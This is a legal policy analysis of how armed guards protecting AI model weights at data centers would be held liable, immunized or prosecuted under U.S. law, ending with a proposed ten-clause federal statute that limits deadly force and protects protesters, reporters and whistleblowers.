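The Constitution mainly restrains governments, so the protester can sue this guard for violating the right to free speech or the right against unreasonable seizure only if the shooting is state action. Here, that means conduct by a private person that the law treats as the government's own.

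### How a private guard's act becomes state action

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a similar guard in *Griffin v. Maryland* (1964). Glen Echo, a private amusement park near Washington that refused to admit Black customers, hired its guards from a detective agency. The county had made one of them, Francis Collins, a special deputy sheriff at the park's request. In 1960 he told five Black visitors to leave and arrested them for trespassing when they stayed.

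The Court reversed their convictions. It held that a person who has state authority and purports to use it is acting for the state, even if he could have done the same thing as a private citizen or if state law didn't authorize what he did. Collins was therefore acting for the state, even though a private company employed him and he was enforcing the park's own policy.

A guard at the example site who held a state commission, wore the badge and shouted "police" before firing would almost certainly be a state actor. The same guard probably wouldn't be one if he shot a colleague in a quarrel over money. Holding a state license or calling the police doesn't normally make a guard without a commission a state actor.

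The rule would also affect the guards' daily work. Commissioned guards would be bound by the same constitutional limits as city police if they seized a protester's camera or cleared people off a public sidewalk because of their signs. An AI company that wants its guards to have police powers may not have considered this.

### Suing a guard with state police powers

A federal law from 1871, now 42 U.S.C. 1983, lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting under state authority. Plaintiffs who win can usually recover attorney's fees as well as damages, so lawyers have a reason to take cases over minor injuries.

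In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution bars police from shooting a fleeing suspect who poses no serious danger. A Memphis officer had killed an unarmed 15-year-old burglar who was climbing a fence. The Court did allow police to shoot when necessary to stop someone from escaping who has threatened an officer with a weapon or committed a seriously violent crime, after a warning if there is time for one. A commissioned guard might therefore lawfully shoot a fleeing raider who had pointed a rifle at him two minutes earlier, while an ordinary guard who did so would risk prosecution in most states.

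The protester's case would depend on whether a reasonable officer could have mistaken him for one of the raiders. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider the whole encounter, not only the moment of the shot. If the guard had been watching the protesters on camera all evening, that would count against him.

The company is harder to hold liable under section 1983 than under ordinary injury law. Most federal courts hold a company liable under that section only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, such as a standing order to stop fleeing people by any means necessary. The victim would usually add a state-law claim, which can make the employer liable without proof of such a policy. Some states complicate that claim by giving specially commissioned officers the immunities of public officials. The county would not normally be liable merely for issuing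 the commission.

### Whether the guard gets qualified immunity

Qualified immunity spares officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. A police officer can ask a judge to dismiss the case on this ground before trial and can appeal at once if the judge refuses. A contract guard at the example site probably couldn't do either.

In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), an inmate at a private prison in Tennessee sued two guards who he said had injured him with tight restraints. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the guards had no qualified immunity. It found no firm tradition of immunity for privately employed prison guards. It also thought the main reason for immunity, the fear that lawsuits make officials timid, applied less to a private business. A security company whose guards are too timid can lose its contract to a competitor. It can also buy insurance and offer higher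 pay to people willing to risk being sued. The Court limited its ruling to companies that run a large, lengthy operation for profit with little direct government supervision.

*Filarsky v. Delia* (2012) falls on the other side of that limit. The city of Rialto, California, had hired a private lawyer, Steve Filarsky, to help investigate a firefighter it suspected of abusing sick leave. The firefighter sued over an order to bring building materials out of his house for inspection. The Court decided unanimously that Filarsky could claim qualified immunity. It noted that many private people did public work part-time in 1871, and that without immunity a temporary helper could face a lawsuit alone while the city employees beside him were protected.

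The example site's guards are much closer to the prison guards, because a profit-making company employs them full-time and directs their work. A federal appeals court took a similar view in *Bracken v. Okura* (2017), when it refused qualified immunity to an off-duty Honolulu police officer working as a paid guard at a hotel. The guards' lawyer could answer that railroads employed private police before Congress passed section 1983. A guard who had followed a sheriff's deputy's orders during the raid would have the strongest argument for immunity.

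Even if immunity were available, it wouldn't necessarily protect the guard, because police have known since 1985 that they may not shoot a harmless person for running away. However, judges often require an earlier case with very similar facts before they call the law clearly established, and few earlier cases are likely to involve a protester mistaken for a data thief.

### Federal powers on a private payroll

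If a guard with federal powers shoots someone, that person normally can't sue under section 1983, because it covers people acting under state law. Congress has never passed an equivalent for federal officers. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed such a suit anyway, against federal narcotics agents who had searched a man's Brooklyn apartment and arrested him without a warrant.

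Since 1980 the Court has refused every request to extend *Bivens*, and two of the refusals involved private companies. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), a federal prisoner with a heart condition had a heart attack after staff at a private halfway house made him take the stairs. The Court held that people can't bring a *Bivens* suit against a company, even one doing the government's work. In *Minneci v. Pollard* (2012), an inmate who had broken both elbows at a privately run federal prison accused its employees of mistreating him. The Court refused to let him sue them under the Constitution because state injury law already covered that kind of harm, as it does shootings.

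*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) nearly ruled out the remaining cases. A Border Patrol agent had thrown an innkeeper to the ground outside his inn near the Canadian border. The Court said judges should not allow a new kind of *Bivens* claim if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide whether to permit it, and there is almost always such a reason. In *Goldey v. Fields* (2025), the Court rejected a claim by a federal prisoner who said officers had beaten him.

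The protester would therefore have to sue the guard and the company under state law, much as if the guard had no federal powers. He couldn't normally sue the government, because the Federal Tort Claims Act makes the United States liable for wrongs by its own employees but not by contractors, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). The government might still be liable if one of its employees had been careless, for instance by certifying a guard who had failed the shooting test.

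It is harder to say whether a guard deputized by the Marshals Service is a federal employee. The Act's definition includes people who act for an agency "in an official capacity", even temporarily and without federal pay. If a court found that the guard fits this definition, the United States would replace him as the defendant, and he would owe nothing personally. But his private employer hires him, pays him and directs most of his work, which weighs against treating him as a federal employee. Congress told the government to treat armed airline pilots as its employees, but it has not done so for private guards with special deputations.

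### What contractors can argue after two rulings in 2026

A company that guards a site for a federal agency may argue in its defense that it only did what the government told it to do. This defense comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), in which the Supreme Court protected a contractor whose government work on the Missouri River had washed away part of someone's land. In 2026 the Court made clear that the defense is narrow.

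*GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026) concerns a private immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado. GEO made detainees clean the common areas without pay and punished those who refused with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. It paid detainees $1 a day for other work. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued in 2014. GEO said that ICE had authorized both policies, but the trial judge found that the contract didn't tell GEO to adopt them and that a trial was needed.

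On February 25, 2026, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that GEO could not appeal before trial. The Court held that *Yearsley* lets a contractor argue at trial, and on a later appeal, that it acted lawfully, but does not give it the government's immunity from suit. None of the justices decided whether GEO had broken the law.

A security company at a data center could thus face years of litigation even if it eventually won. A law firm's commentary, *How Justices GEO Ruling Resets Govt Contractor Litigation*, suggests that the ruling's reasoning could also affect contractors' defenses other than *Yearsley*, including qualified immunity.

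*Hencely*, decided two months later, involved work closer to guarding. The military contractor Fluor was responsible for supervising Ahmad Nayeb, an Afghan employee at the American base at Bagram. Nayeb, a member of the Taliban, built a bomb on the base with tools he didn't need for his job. In November 2016 he walked around unescorted for nearly an hour before setting it off. The explosion killed five people and permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had stopped to question Nayeb. The Army's investigation mainly blamed Fluor's lax supervision.

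Hencely sued under South Carolina law, and two lower courts held that federal law blocked suits over a contractor's part in combat operations. The Supreme Court disagreed 6–3, holding that federal law does not block such a suit when the government neither ordered nor authorized the contractor's conduct. It sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor had been negligent. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that state courts should not judge security arrangements on a base in a war zone. That argument would be much weaker for a data center inside the United States.

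The majority relied on a comparison from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A helicopter maker may avoid liability for a dangerous escape hatch if the government approved that exact design. But if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker must follow state safety law.

Most guarding contracts would resemble the order for the air conditioner. If an agency told the company only to keep thieves out of the data hall, the company couldn't blame the government for a guard's decision to shoot. If the agency's rules forbade shooting at people who were running away and a guard did it anyway, the company would be in Fluor's position. If the rules told guards to shoot anyone who ran off with a drive, a guard who did so would be following instructions, but *Yearsley* protects a contractor only when the government's instructions were lawful.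 An order to shoot harmless thieves would violate the Fourth Amendment. The defense therefore helps mainly when the shooting was lawful anyway.

States can also regulate federal contractors like any other company unless Congress says otherwise. Washington State's attorney general sued GEO for underpaying detained workers, and an appeals court upheld the judgment requiring it to pay them at least the state minimum wage, according to *Legal Accountability for Private Prison Companies Operating ICE Detention Facilities* (2026). By the same principle, a state could usually apply its licensing and training rules to a contractor's guards at a data center. States have much less power over federal officers. On November 17, 2026, a federal judge permanently barred California from enforcing its rules on masks and identification against them.

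### A federal officer

If a federal officer fired the shot, the runner generally has to sue the United States and not the officer. For example, Law360's *DOJ Officials Immune From NJ Mayor's False Arrest Suit* reports that in September 2026 a federal court dismissed Newark mayor Ras Baraka's suit over his arrest outside an ICE facility, because the Tort Claims Act made the officials he had sued immune.

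The government is at least certain to be able to pay a judgment. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, its liability depends on whether a private person who did the same thing would be liable under state law. The Act normally excludes battery and false arrest, but since 1974 it has allowed these claims when a federal law enforcement officer was responsible. The victim must first file a claim with the agency, usually within two years. A judge decides the case without a jury and can't award punitive damages.

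The Supreme Court removed one obstacle to such suits in *Martin v. United States* (2025). In 2017 an FBI team looking for a gang hideout in suburban Atlanta raided the wrong house after its leader relied on his personal GPS device and missed the street sign. The agents set off a stun grenade, dragged Hilliard Toi Cliatt out of a closet and pointed a gun at his partner, Curtrina Martin. An appeals court ruled that the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law, protected the government if the agents' actions had some connection to federal policy and reasonably complied with federal law. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defense.

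The family had not yet won, because the Court sent the case back for the appeals court to consider another exception to the Act, one that bars claims over decisions involving official discretion. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that there was reason to doubt the exception covered the raid. Some lower courts don't apply it to careless or unconstitutional police conduct, while others read it more broadly. A protester shot by a federal officer could lose on this ground, because the government might argue that deciding when to fire is a matter of discretion.

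### Who can prosecute

A state can prosecute an ordinary guard or one with state police powers for an unlawful shooting. The Justice Department can also prosecute anyone, including a private employee, who willfully violates another person's constitutional rights while using official authority. In *Williams v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the federal conviction of a private detective who held a special police officer's card from the city of Miami. A lumber company had hired him to find out who was stealing from it, and he beat confessions out of several suspects.

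*In re Neagle* (1890) makes it harder for a state to prosecute someone acting under federal authority. The U.S. attorney general had sent a deputy marshal, David Neagle, to protect U.S. Supreme Court Justice Stephen Field from David Terry, who had threatened him. When Terry attacked Field, Neagle shot Terry dead, and California charged Neagle with murder. The Supreme Court ordered Neagle's release because federal law had authorized him to protect Field and he had done only what was "necessary and proper" for that duty.

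The extent of this immunity became a national dispute in 2026. In January, federal agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti during an immigration operation in Minneapolis. Associated Press' *Minnesota prosecutors obtain long withheld evidence in investigation into protest shooting deaths* (2026) reported that state prosecutors did not get key evidence until July. In October, Pretti's parents told CNN that they still had no answers and accused the Justice Department of violating their rights under a federal victims' law (Edwards and Wild, 2026, *Alex Pretti’s family say they have no answers*).

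Minneapolis prosecutors have charged two ICE officers over other incidents, both of which Silverman, in *Top DHS Lawyer Slams States Prosecuting ICE Agents*, describes:

- Gregory Morgan faces two assault charges for pointing his gun at the occupants of a car on a highway on February 5. His lawyers say that the car had swerved at him twice and that he feared for his safety.
- Christian Castro faces four assault charges and one of falsely reporting a crime. Prosecutors say that he fired through the front door of a house on January 14 and hit Julio Sosa-Celis in the leg, with children inside.

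Morgan wants to move his case to federal court and have it dismissed there on the ground of federal immunity. *ICE agent trial* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the judge held a two-day hearing on the transfer in October and that Morgan's lawyers were still arguing for it in mid-November. James Percival, the top lawyer at DHS, calls such prosecutions "unconstitutional to the point of being frivolous". His claim goes further than *Neagle*, which protects an officer only if federal law authorized the act and he did no more than his duty required. Courts today generally also ask whether the officer reasonably believed his conduct was necessary.

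Castro's case shows why state prosecution matters, because without it he would face no charge for the shooting itself. Rose and Mannix (2026), in *Trump’s DOJ Blocked Serious ICE Shooting Charge*, reported that a federal prosecutor wanted to bring civil rights charges, but Justice Department leaders allowed him to charge Castro only with lying to investigators. The prosecutor wrote that he had fought the decision as hard as he could. Castro has pleaded not guilty to the federal charges.

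A contract guard with federal powers might not get the same immunity. In *Martin*, the Supreme Court noted that *Neagle* has protected only federal officers carrying out their duties. A guard with a special deputation could answer that he is a deputy marshal with a protective assignment, as Neagle was. But his deputation would have to be lawful, and the legal basis for deputizing guards at the example site is weak. If a judge found the deputation invalid, the guard could lose his immunity. A guard whom the Energy Department had armed under section 161k would have a firmer legal basis but would find it harder to argue that he is a federal officer.

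### Does federal authority leave the victim worse off?

A fair criticism of giving the guards federal powers is that it would weaken the constitutional rights of anyone they shoot. A person shot by a state-commissioned guard can sue him under section 1983. If the guard had federal powers instead, the victim would almost certainly have no constitutional claim for damages. Federal status may also leave the decision to prosecute to a Justice Department that had helped create the force.

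The critics' claim is only partly true of money. A victim of a contract guard with federal powers can normally sue both the guard and the company under state law, and *GEO* and *Hencely* made it harder for the company to avoid paying. A victim of a federal officer gets no jury trial or punitive damages but can collect from the government, which may be better than winning against a small security company that goes bankrupt. The worst result would be for a court to treat the guard as a federal employee and then apply the exception for official discretion, because the victim could then be unable to recover from either the guard or the government.

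Supporters of broad legal protection can argue that guards who fear financial ruin will not act. A bad shooting could cost far more than a contract guard earns, and a guard who hesitates at the data hall door may let armed raiders in. Insurance can ease much of this worry. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments paid 99.98 percent of the money that victims recovered from police in the civil rights cases she studied. With the AI company's backing, a security company could promise in its guards' contracts to pay what victims recover from them, without limiting victims' claims. Senator Cotton's drone bill instead protects guards partly by taking claims away from victims.

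A promise to pay damages doesn't help a guard who faces prison. But even ordinary guards may shoot to defend themselves and each other when raiders at the door point guns at them, which is when the need to act is greatest. Fear of prosecution would mainly stop guards from shooting at people who are running away, and some hesitation is useful when a protester gets inside the fence.

The following table assumes that the shooting was wrongful and that Congress has passed no special law on liability:

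| Who fired | Whom the victim can sue | Who usually pays | Who can prosecute | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private guard | Guard and employer under state law; perhaps the AI company | Employer and its insurer | State | Self-defense or defense of others |
| Contract guard with state police powers | The same, plus the guard under section 1983 | Employer and its insurer | State; Justice Department for willful civil rights violations | Lawful use of police force; qualified immunity, which courts would probably refuse |
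| Contract guard with federal powers | Guard and employer under state law; the United States only if the guard counts as its employee | Employer and its insurer, or the United States in that case | State, unless the guard has federal immunity; Justice Department | Employer: the government lawfully ordered the act. Guard: *Neagle*, if he counts as a federal officer |
| Federal officer | The United States under the Tort Claims Act | The United States | State, unless *Neagle* applies; Justice Department | Government: official discretion. Officer: *Neagle* against state charges |

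## What would a federal law for guards of model weights have to say?

A federal law for these guards would have to name the buildings it covers and put an agency in charge. It would also have to settle what the guards may arrest people for, when they may shoot and who pays for their mistakes. Nobody appears to have proposed such a law for AI sites. Senator Cotton's bill comes closest, but it concerns only drones. The ten-clause draft below is therefore an illustration, drawn largely from existing laws.

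### The nuclear industry's request in 1980

In February 1980, the nuclear industry's trade group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, told the NRC that guards at private nuclear sites needed a similar federal law, covering deadly force, pursuit, and holding and searching suspects. The group also wanted trespassing in a plant's protected area to be a federal crime.

John Ahearne, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980), replied that nobody had clearly established the need to give guards more legal protection. He thought a federal trespass law would reach far into matters that traditionally belong to the states. He attached the commission's reasoning from 1978, which was that armed private guards already worked at banks, airports and shopping centers, and ordinary self-defense law was enough for them. The commission did not expect a guard to use force on an intruder who used none. An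 earlier study had concluded that well-trained private guards could be as effective as federal ones.

This is a serious argument against a law for AI sites, because private guards have protected nuclear plants for decades without a federal power of arrest. Supporters of the law could answer that plant guards have little reason to chase anyone, since a thief can't carry off a reactor's fuel. But the commission's 1978 reasoning also covered sites with weapons-usable material, which thieves can carry.

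### What carries over from the Atomic Energy Act

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, and also examines a separate idea for licensing AI models. Several of its conclusions apply to a guard force, although designing one was not its aim.

Mark and Scher argue that Congress must act first. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a power of great economic or political importance, and they find no agency with general authority over frontier models. An agency that used an old statute to arm guards at private AI sites would probably face the same objection.

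The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules, which cover even private research on nuclear weapons, also provide a precedent for arrests over stolen information. Energy Department regulations let the department's guards arrest people for illegally passing on or receiving the "Restricted Data" that these rules protect.

The comparison is weaker on ownership and scarcity. The 1946 version of the act made the government the owner of all fissile material in the country, and the guard provision still depends on federal property, whereas companies have owned their weights from the start. Mark and Scher add that bomb-making requires materials the public can't easily get, while the means of developing AI are much easier to obtain. Guarding a few buildings therefore can't contain AI the way guarding uranium helped contain nuclear weapons.

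They worry most about slow rulemaking. A significant federal rule can go through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a public comment period of 30 to 60 days. These steps could take eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. They want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of this process. That advice is only partly right for guards. Delay is a real problem, since nuclear plants waited four years for the guidelines on heavier weapons under section 161A, but the public should have a say in rules on when guards may shoot people. Congress could let the agency issue temporary rules at once and collect comments while they are in force.

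### A draft in ten clauses

1. Coverage: A company may ask the secretary of energy to list a building. The secretary must list it if it meets federal security standards and holds readable weights of a model that could help someone cause mass deaths. Weights that the developer has published don't count.
2. Supervision: The Energy Department trains, inspects and can remove the guards. The attorney general must approve the rules on arrest and force.
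3. Guards: The secretary appoints each guard after a background check and training. Guards must requalify every year.
4. Weapons: Guards may carry handguns and semi-automatic rifles. The secretary may approve other weapons for a particular site after studying the danger to its neighbors.
5. Arrests: Guards may arrest anyone they reasonably believe is stealing, copying or sabotaging covered weights, violently attacking people at the site, entering the grounds armed, or breaking into the building. They may follow a fleeing suspect off the site until police take over.
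6. Deadly force: Guards may shoot only when necessary to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to stop the escape of someone who has used or threatened such force and would remain dangerous. Theft alone is never enough.
7. Liability: The United States compensates victims as it would if its own officers had injured them, and recovers the money from a company that broke the rules.
8. State law: State gun and licensing laws give way only where they would prevent an appointed guard from doing this job. State criminal law still applies.
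9. Oversight: Guards wear cameras, the department's inspector general investigates every shooting, and the secretary may suspend a guard or a site at once. The act expires after five years.
10. Speech: Guards may not arrest anyone for peaceful protest, for filming or for reporting news. They may not investigate employees, and the company may not punish whistleblowers.

### Which models and buildings

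Two Senate bills show different ways to define a dangerous model, though neither is about guards. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced as S. 5616, would have let the Commerce Department block a model's release. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced as S. 5061 in July, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model at least 21 days before release. In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding judged the bill unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in January, and AIP's bill tracker (2026) showed no cosponsors.

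| | 2024 bill | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a model | Training took more than 10^26 operations, and the model is either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or cyber operations | The model performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, economic security, or public health or safety |
| Unreleased models | Excluded until people in the United States can use them | Included, but the duty to give access begins only as release approaches |
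| Who updates the test | The commerce secretary recommends changes to Congress at least every two years | A new board at NIST reassesses the technical evaluations |

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a company knows roughly how many operations it used, but it goes out of date as better training methods let developers build stronger models with less computing. The 2024 bill's requirement that people in the United States can use the model would be a worse flaw in a guard law, because it would exclude unreleased models. A thief gains most from these, and the company may have withheld them because they are too dangerous.

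The same bill defined a covered data center as machines that can together perform 10^20 operations a second. At that theoretical speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take less than 12 days. The definition suits a law about training, but it would not cover a small storage building with a backup copy of the weights. A guard law should depend on whether a site holds the weights, regardless of its computing power.

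Warner's capability test is closer to the reason for having guards. But its wording is too broad for a law that arms them, because "national economic security" could cover a model that is merely valuable. The draft narrows the test to models that could help cause mass deaths. A capability test could also miss a model halfway through training, which may not have been evaluated yet. The secretary could provisionally list a building once a training run passed a compute threshold, and remove it if the finished model proved harmless.

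Guards must know before their shift whether they have these powers, and an official list of buildings gives them a simpler answer than either test. The word "readable" would exclude a vault that holds only encrypted drives, with the keys elsewhere. The example site would qualify because its servers must decrypt the weights to run the model.

The law needs to guard against favoritism in deciding which companies are listed. Mark and Scher advise regulators to apply clear standards and document their reasons, because a company might claim that the government treated it differently from its competitors without a rational basis. They think courts would very rarely accept that claim in a licensing case, so the statute itself needs to give a company refused a listing the right to written reasons and an appeal.

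### Who supervises and who may serve

The Energy Department is the natural supervisor because it already writes rules for privately employed guards and investigates what they do. The Commerce Department knows more about AI, and the 2024 bill would have put its new AI office there, but it has no comparable guard force. Warner's bill would give the NSA experience with the models, but an intelligence agency is a poor choice to supervise people who arrest Americans. A sensible division would have technical experts at NIST assess the models and the Energy Department supervise the guards, so that the agency running the force could not enlarge it by declaring more models dangerous.

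The Constitution limits how much of this authority Congress can leave to companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers help set hours and wages for their competitors. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission made the final decisions. Both cases concerned regulation, and private people have made arrests for centuries, so a court would probably accept privately employed guards. The AI company could organize their shifts, but the government should write the rules on force and decide which guards get legal authority.

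The board in Warner's bill would be the wrong body to make those decisions. It would include experts from AI companies, and its members would vote on replacements when someone left. That may be acceptable for a board that gives technical advice, but if it also decided which developers could have an armed force, a rejected company could object that its competitors had helped to exercise federal power.

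A related obstacle is the Appointments Clause, which prescribes how people become "officers of the United States". In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court applied the term to people who hold a continuing government position and exercise significant authority. It is uncertain whether a contract guard with arrest power meets that test. The draft avoids most of the risk by having the secretary appoint each guard, since Congress may let the head of a department appoint lower-ranking officers. But being appointed by a cabinet secretary makes a guard look more like a federal officer, which could strengthen his claim to immunity from state prosecution. Congress would have to address that immunity directly.

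Section 161A in the U.S. Code supplies the minimum for vetting and training, which is a fingerprint check and whatever training in firearms and "tactical maneuvers" the NRC prescribes. Data center guards would also need to learn how to handle demonstrators and recognize the site's own staff, since they would meet both far more often than commandos. Guards could also steal the weights themselves. Warner's board would create ways for developers to assess the risk from employees with access to their AI systems, and a company should apply them to any guard who can open the data hall.

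### Weapons, arrests and the road outside

Semi-automatic rifles would put the guards on more equal terms with a small raiding party. Some states restrict these rifles, so the draft borrows section 161A's power to override such laws. The draft does not make machine guns standard, because long bursts of fire would endanger neighbors and employees. A company that wants machine guns should have to explain why semi-automatic rifles are not enough.

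The draft can rely on existing trade secret law once someone attempts a theft, but Congress would have to create a new offense to let guards act at the fence. Ahearne's warning about states' rights is a reason to keep that offense narrow, so the draft covers only people who enter the grounds armed or break into the building. An unarmed person who climbs the fence would still be committing an ordinary state trespass.

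Congress would base the new offense mainly on its power to regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court enforced a limit on that power in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), when it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because the ban had too little to do with commerce. A law protecting model weights is much easier to justify because AI companies sell access to their models across the country. The *Armored Car Industry Reciprocity Act of 1993* is a helpful precedent. It entitles certain armored car crews to carry weapons in any state while they protect valuable goods in interstate commerce, even when both the crews and the goods are private. Congress could also cite national defense if a foreign state is likely to want the model.

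The draft follows section 161k in allowing guards to chase a suspect who is in direct flight. The guards would have to call the police as soon as a chase began, and the secretary's rules should forbid a high-speed chase over something minor, such as a broken window. Trained investigators with warrants should do detective work, such as searching for stolen drives days after a theft, even though a company might want its guards to do it.

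The Energy Department's rules let guards search an arrested suspect, and the area within reach, for weapons and evidence. The guards must also warn the suspect of the right to remain silent. The draft would copy both rules. The guards could take a drive or a phone from a suspect's bag but could not look through the data on it. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even after a lawful arrest.

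### Could the theft of weights justify a shooting?

The main obstacle is *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). Elton Hymon, a Memphis police officer, shot a young burglar, Edward Garner, at a fence to stop him from escaping, though he was reasonably sure Garner was unarmed. Garner had taken ten dollars and a purse from the house. Tennessee law let officers use "all the necessary means" to arrest a fleeing suspect, and the city police allowed deadly force in burglary cases.

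The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that police could not rely on that law to shoot harmless suspects. It treated the shooting as a "seizure", which the Fourth Amendment requires to be reasonable. It held that the suspect's life outweighed the government's interest in catching him. The Court noted that most police departments had already banned such shootings, with no sign that crime had risen as a result.

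Congress can't authorize an unconstitutional shooting by statute any more than Tennessee could, and guards who act under federal powers must obey the Fourth Amendment.

The Court's test is whether the suspect poses a threat of serious physical harm to the officer or others. Supporters of a broader rule could argue that stealing a dangerous model meets this test, because a thief who takes a model that can help design a pandemic virus may threaten millions of people. The Energy Department reasons this way about nuclear material. An older military rule, which the legal website Chan Robles reprints, went further and allowed deadly force to prevent the theft of "information" that a commander had identified as vital to national security. It is unclear whether that rule is still in force.

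Supporters could also cite *Scott v. Harris* (2007), in which the Supreme Court upheld a deputy's decision to ram a fleeing driver's car because the chase endangered other people. The Court treated *Garner* as one application of a general reasonableness test, so a future court might give great weight to an extraordinary danger.

The facts of a theft still weaken the argument. Before anyone could die as a result, the thief may have to decrypt the weights, someone must find machines to run the model, and someone must decide to build a weapon and succeed. A driver speeding toward other cars threatens lives more directly. The Supreme Court also refused in Garner to treat every burglary as dangerous. The dissenting justices pointed to 2.8 million violent crimes during household burglaries over ten years. The majority answered that only 3.8 percent of burglaries involved violence and that Garner's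 burglary did not by itself make him dangerous. A judge could likewise reject a statement by Congress that every theft of listed weights threatens lives.

A guard also can't see whether a fleeing person is carrying the weights. Guards who stop a plutonium thief get the plutonium back, but weights are easy to copy, so killing the person who has the drive achieves nothing if an accomplice has already sent the file to someone else.

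For these reasons the draft does not allow guards to shoot over theft alone. A court might hold a broader rule unconstitutional when trying a guard who relied on it. The draft does let a guard shoot an escaping raider who has threatened people with a gun and is still dangerous, which *Garner* permits. It follows the Energy Department in requiring guards to shout a warning when feasible and in banning warning shots. It should also adopt the NRC's 1978 position that the guard, not his supervisor or employer, decides whether to shoot, so that no company could order its guards to shoot every fleeing thief.

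### Compensation and state law

Like the law on armed airline pilots, the draft lets victims sue the United States. The clause should also state that the government can't avoid liability by arguing that the decision to shoot was a matter of official discretion. The government would recover its costs from the AI company or the guard contractor if either had, for instance, skipped training or hidden complaints. Without that provision, taxpayers would pay for a rich company's carelessness.

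The guard himself would owe damages only for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. The draft would protect him from financial ruin after an honest mistake, but not from prosecution. Congress could provide that a guard who shoots someone outside the act's limits acts without federal authority, which would make it harder for him to claim the immunity that protected the marshal in *Neagle*. He could still ask a federal court to hear the case, and the court would decide whether he had acted within those limits.

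Congress could override all state regulation of the guards, which would give a company with campuses in several states one set of rules. But that would also end state agencies' power to take away a bad guard's license. The draft leaves state licensing in place unless it blocks something the federal rules require or allow. Congress can't order local police to answer a data center's alarms, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government may not compel state and local officers to carry out a federal program. So the company or the Energy Department would have to negotiate agreements with the sheriff and probably pay for training.

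### Cameras, secrets and an end date

Courts judging a shooting must consider the whole encounter, including what came before the shooting, under *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), so body cameras should run whenever a guard responds to an alarm or confronts someone. The footage could help a thief because it may show badges, screens and door codes. The inspector general, not the company, should hold it and release the recording of any shooting after blurring those details.

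Security plans need more secrecy than that. In 1980 the nuclear industry asked for its plans to be exempt from public requests, and Ahearne reported that Congress was about to provide the exemption. An AI law would need the same one. It would also have to fit with other disclosure laws. According to King & Spalding, another of Warner's bills, S. 5054, would require large data centers to report their backup power and on-site fuel, and the government would publish annual information about backup generation. Residents have good reasons to want this information, but it could also help a saboteur. The Energy Department could publish yearly totals for the site and keep the location of the fuel tanks secret.

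The department should publish each company's figures on arrests, complaints, shootings and failed tests, since no such argument applies to them. Inspectors should arrive unannounced and send people to try to smuggle weapons in and drives out. A guard who fires his gun should lose it, along with his arrest power, until the investigation ends, as the petroleum reserve's guards do.

An expiry date would make Congress review the force, but Congress can let even a popular law lapse by accident, as it did with the chemical security program in 2023. If that happened here, guards at a listed site would have only the powers of private citizens, and state law might no longer let them carry their rifles. GAO could reduce that risk by reporting on the guards a year before the deadline.

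### Protesters, reporters and whistleblowers

Some nuclear provisions would do harm if Congress copied them. The Energy Department's guards can arrest people for illegally photographing its installations. A similar offense at a data center would let a company's guards detain a journalist who filmed its diesel generators, so the draft omits that offense. Guards could still remove a photographer who had climbed the fence, because trespassing would still be unlawful.

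The First Amendment is less of an obstacle to punishing the theft itself. Mark and Scher conclude that it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. They expect it to be a much greater obstacle to a law that classified AI research, because such a law would stop people from publishing their own work. The guard law should therefore cover the weights but not research papers or reporting about the company.

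Whistleblowers are harder to provide for, because an employee who takes documents to show that a model is unsafe may look exactly like a thief. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. The draft would build on this by requiring guards who stop an employee to seal any drive that the employee says contains evidence for a regulator and send it to the inspector general. The company could not open it. The protection would not cover copying the weights, because no regulator needs an employee to carry them out of the building. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft from June, has a section on protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation, and Congress could apply the same protection to guards who report their own employer.

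### The intruders at the example site

Suppose Congress has passed the draft, the secretary has listed the example site, and the armed intruders arrive on the same night as the protesters.

| What happens | What the guards may do under the draft | What other wording would change |
|---|---|---|
| Armed raiders cut through the fence | Arrest them for entering the grounds armed | Without this offense, guards would need reasonable grounds to suspect an attempted theft or another listed crime |
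| The raiders point rifles at guards in the data hall | Shoot | Nothing, since any private guard could shoot |
| The same raiders run for their vehicle with the drives | Shoot if the raiders are still dangerous and nothing less will stop them | The Justice Department's policy would forbid shooting solely to prevent the escape |
| The vehicle reaches the public road | Follow it and arrest the raiders, unless police take over first | NASA's wording would leave the guards' authority off the site in doubt |
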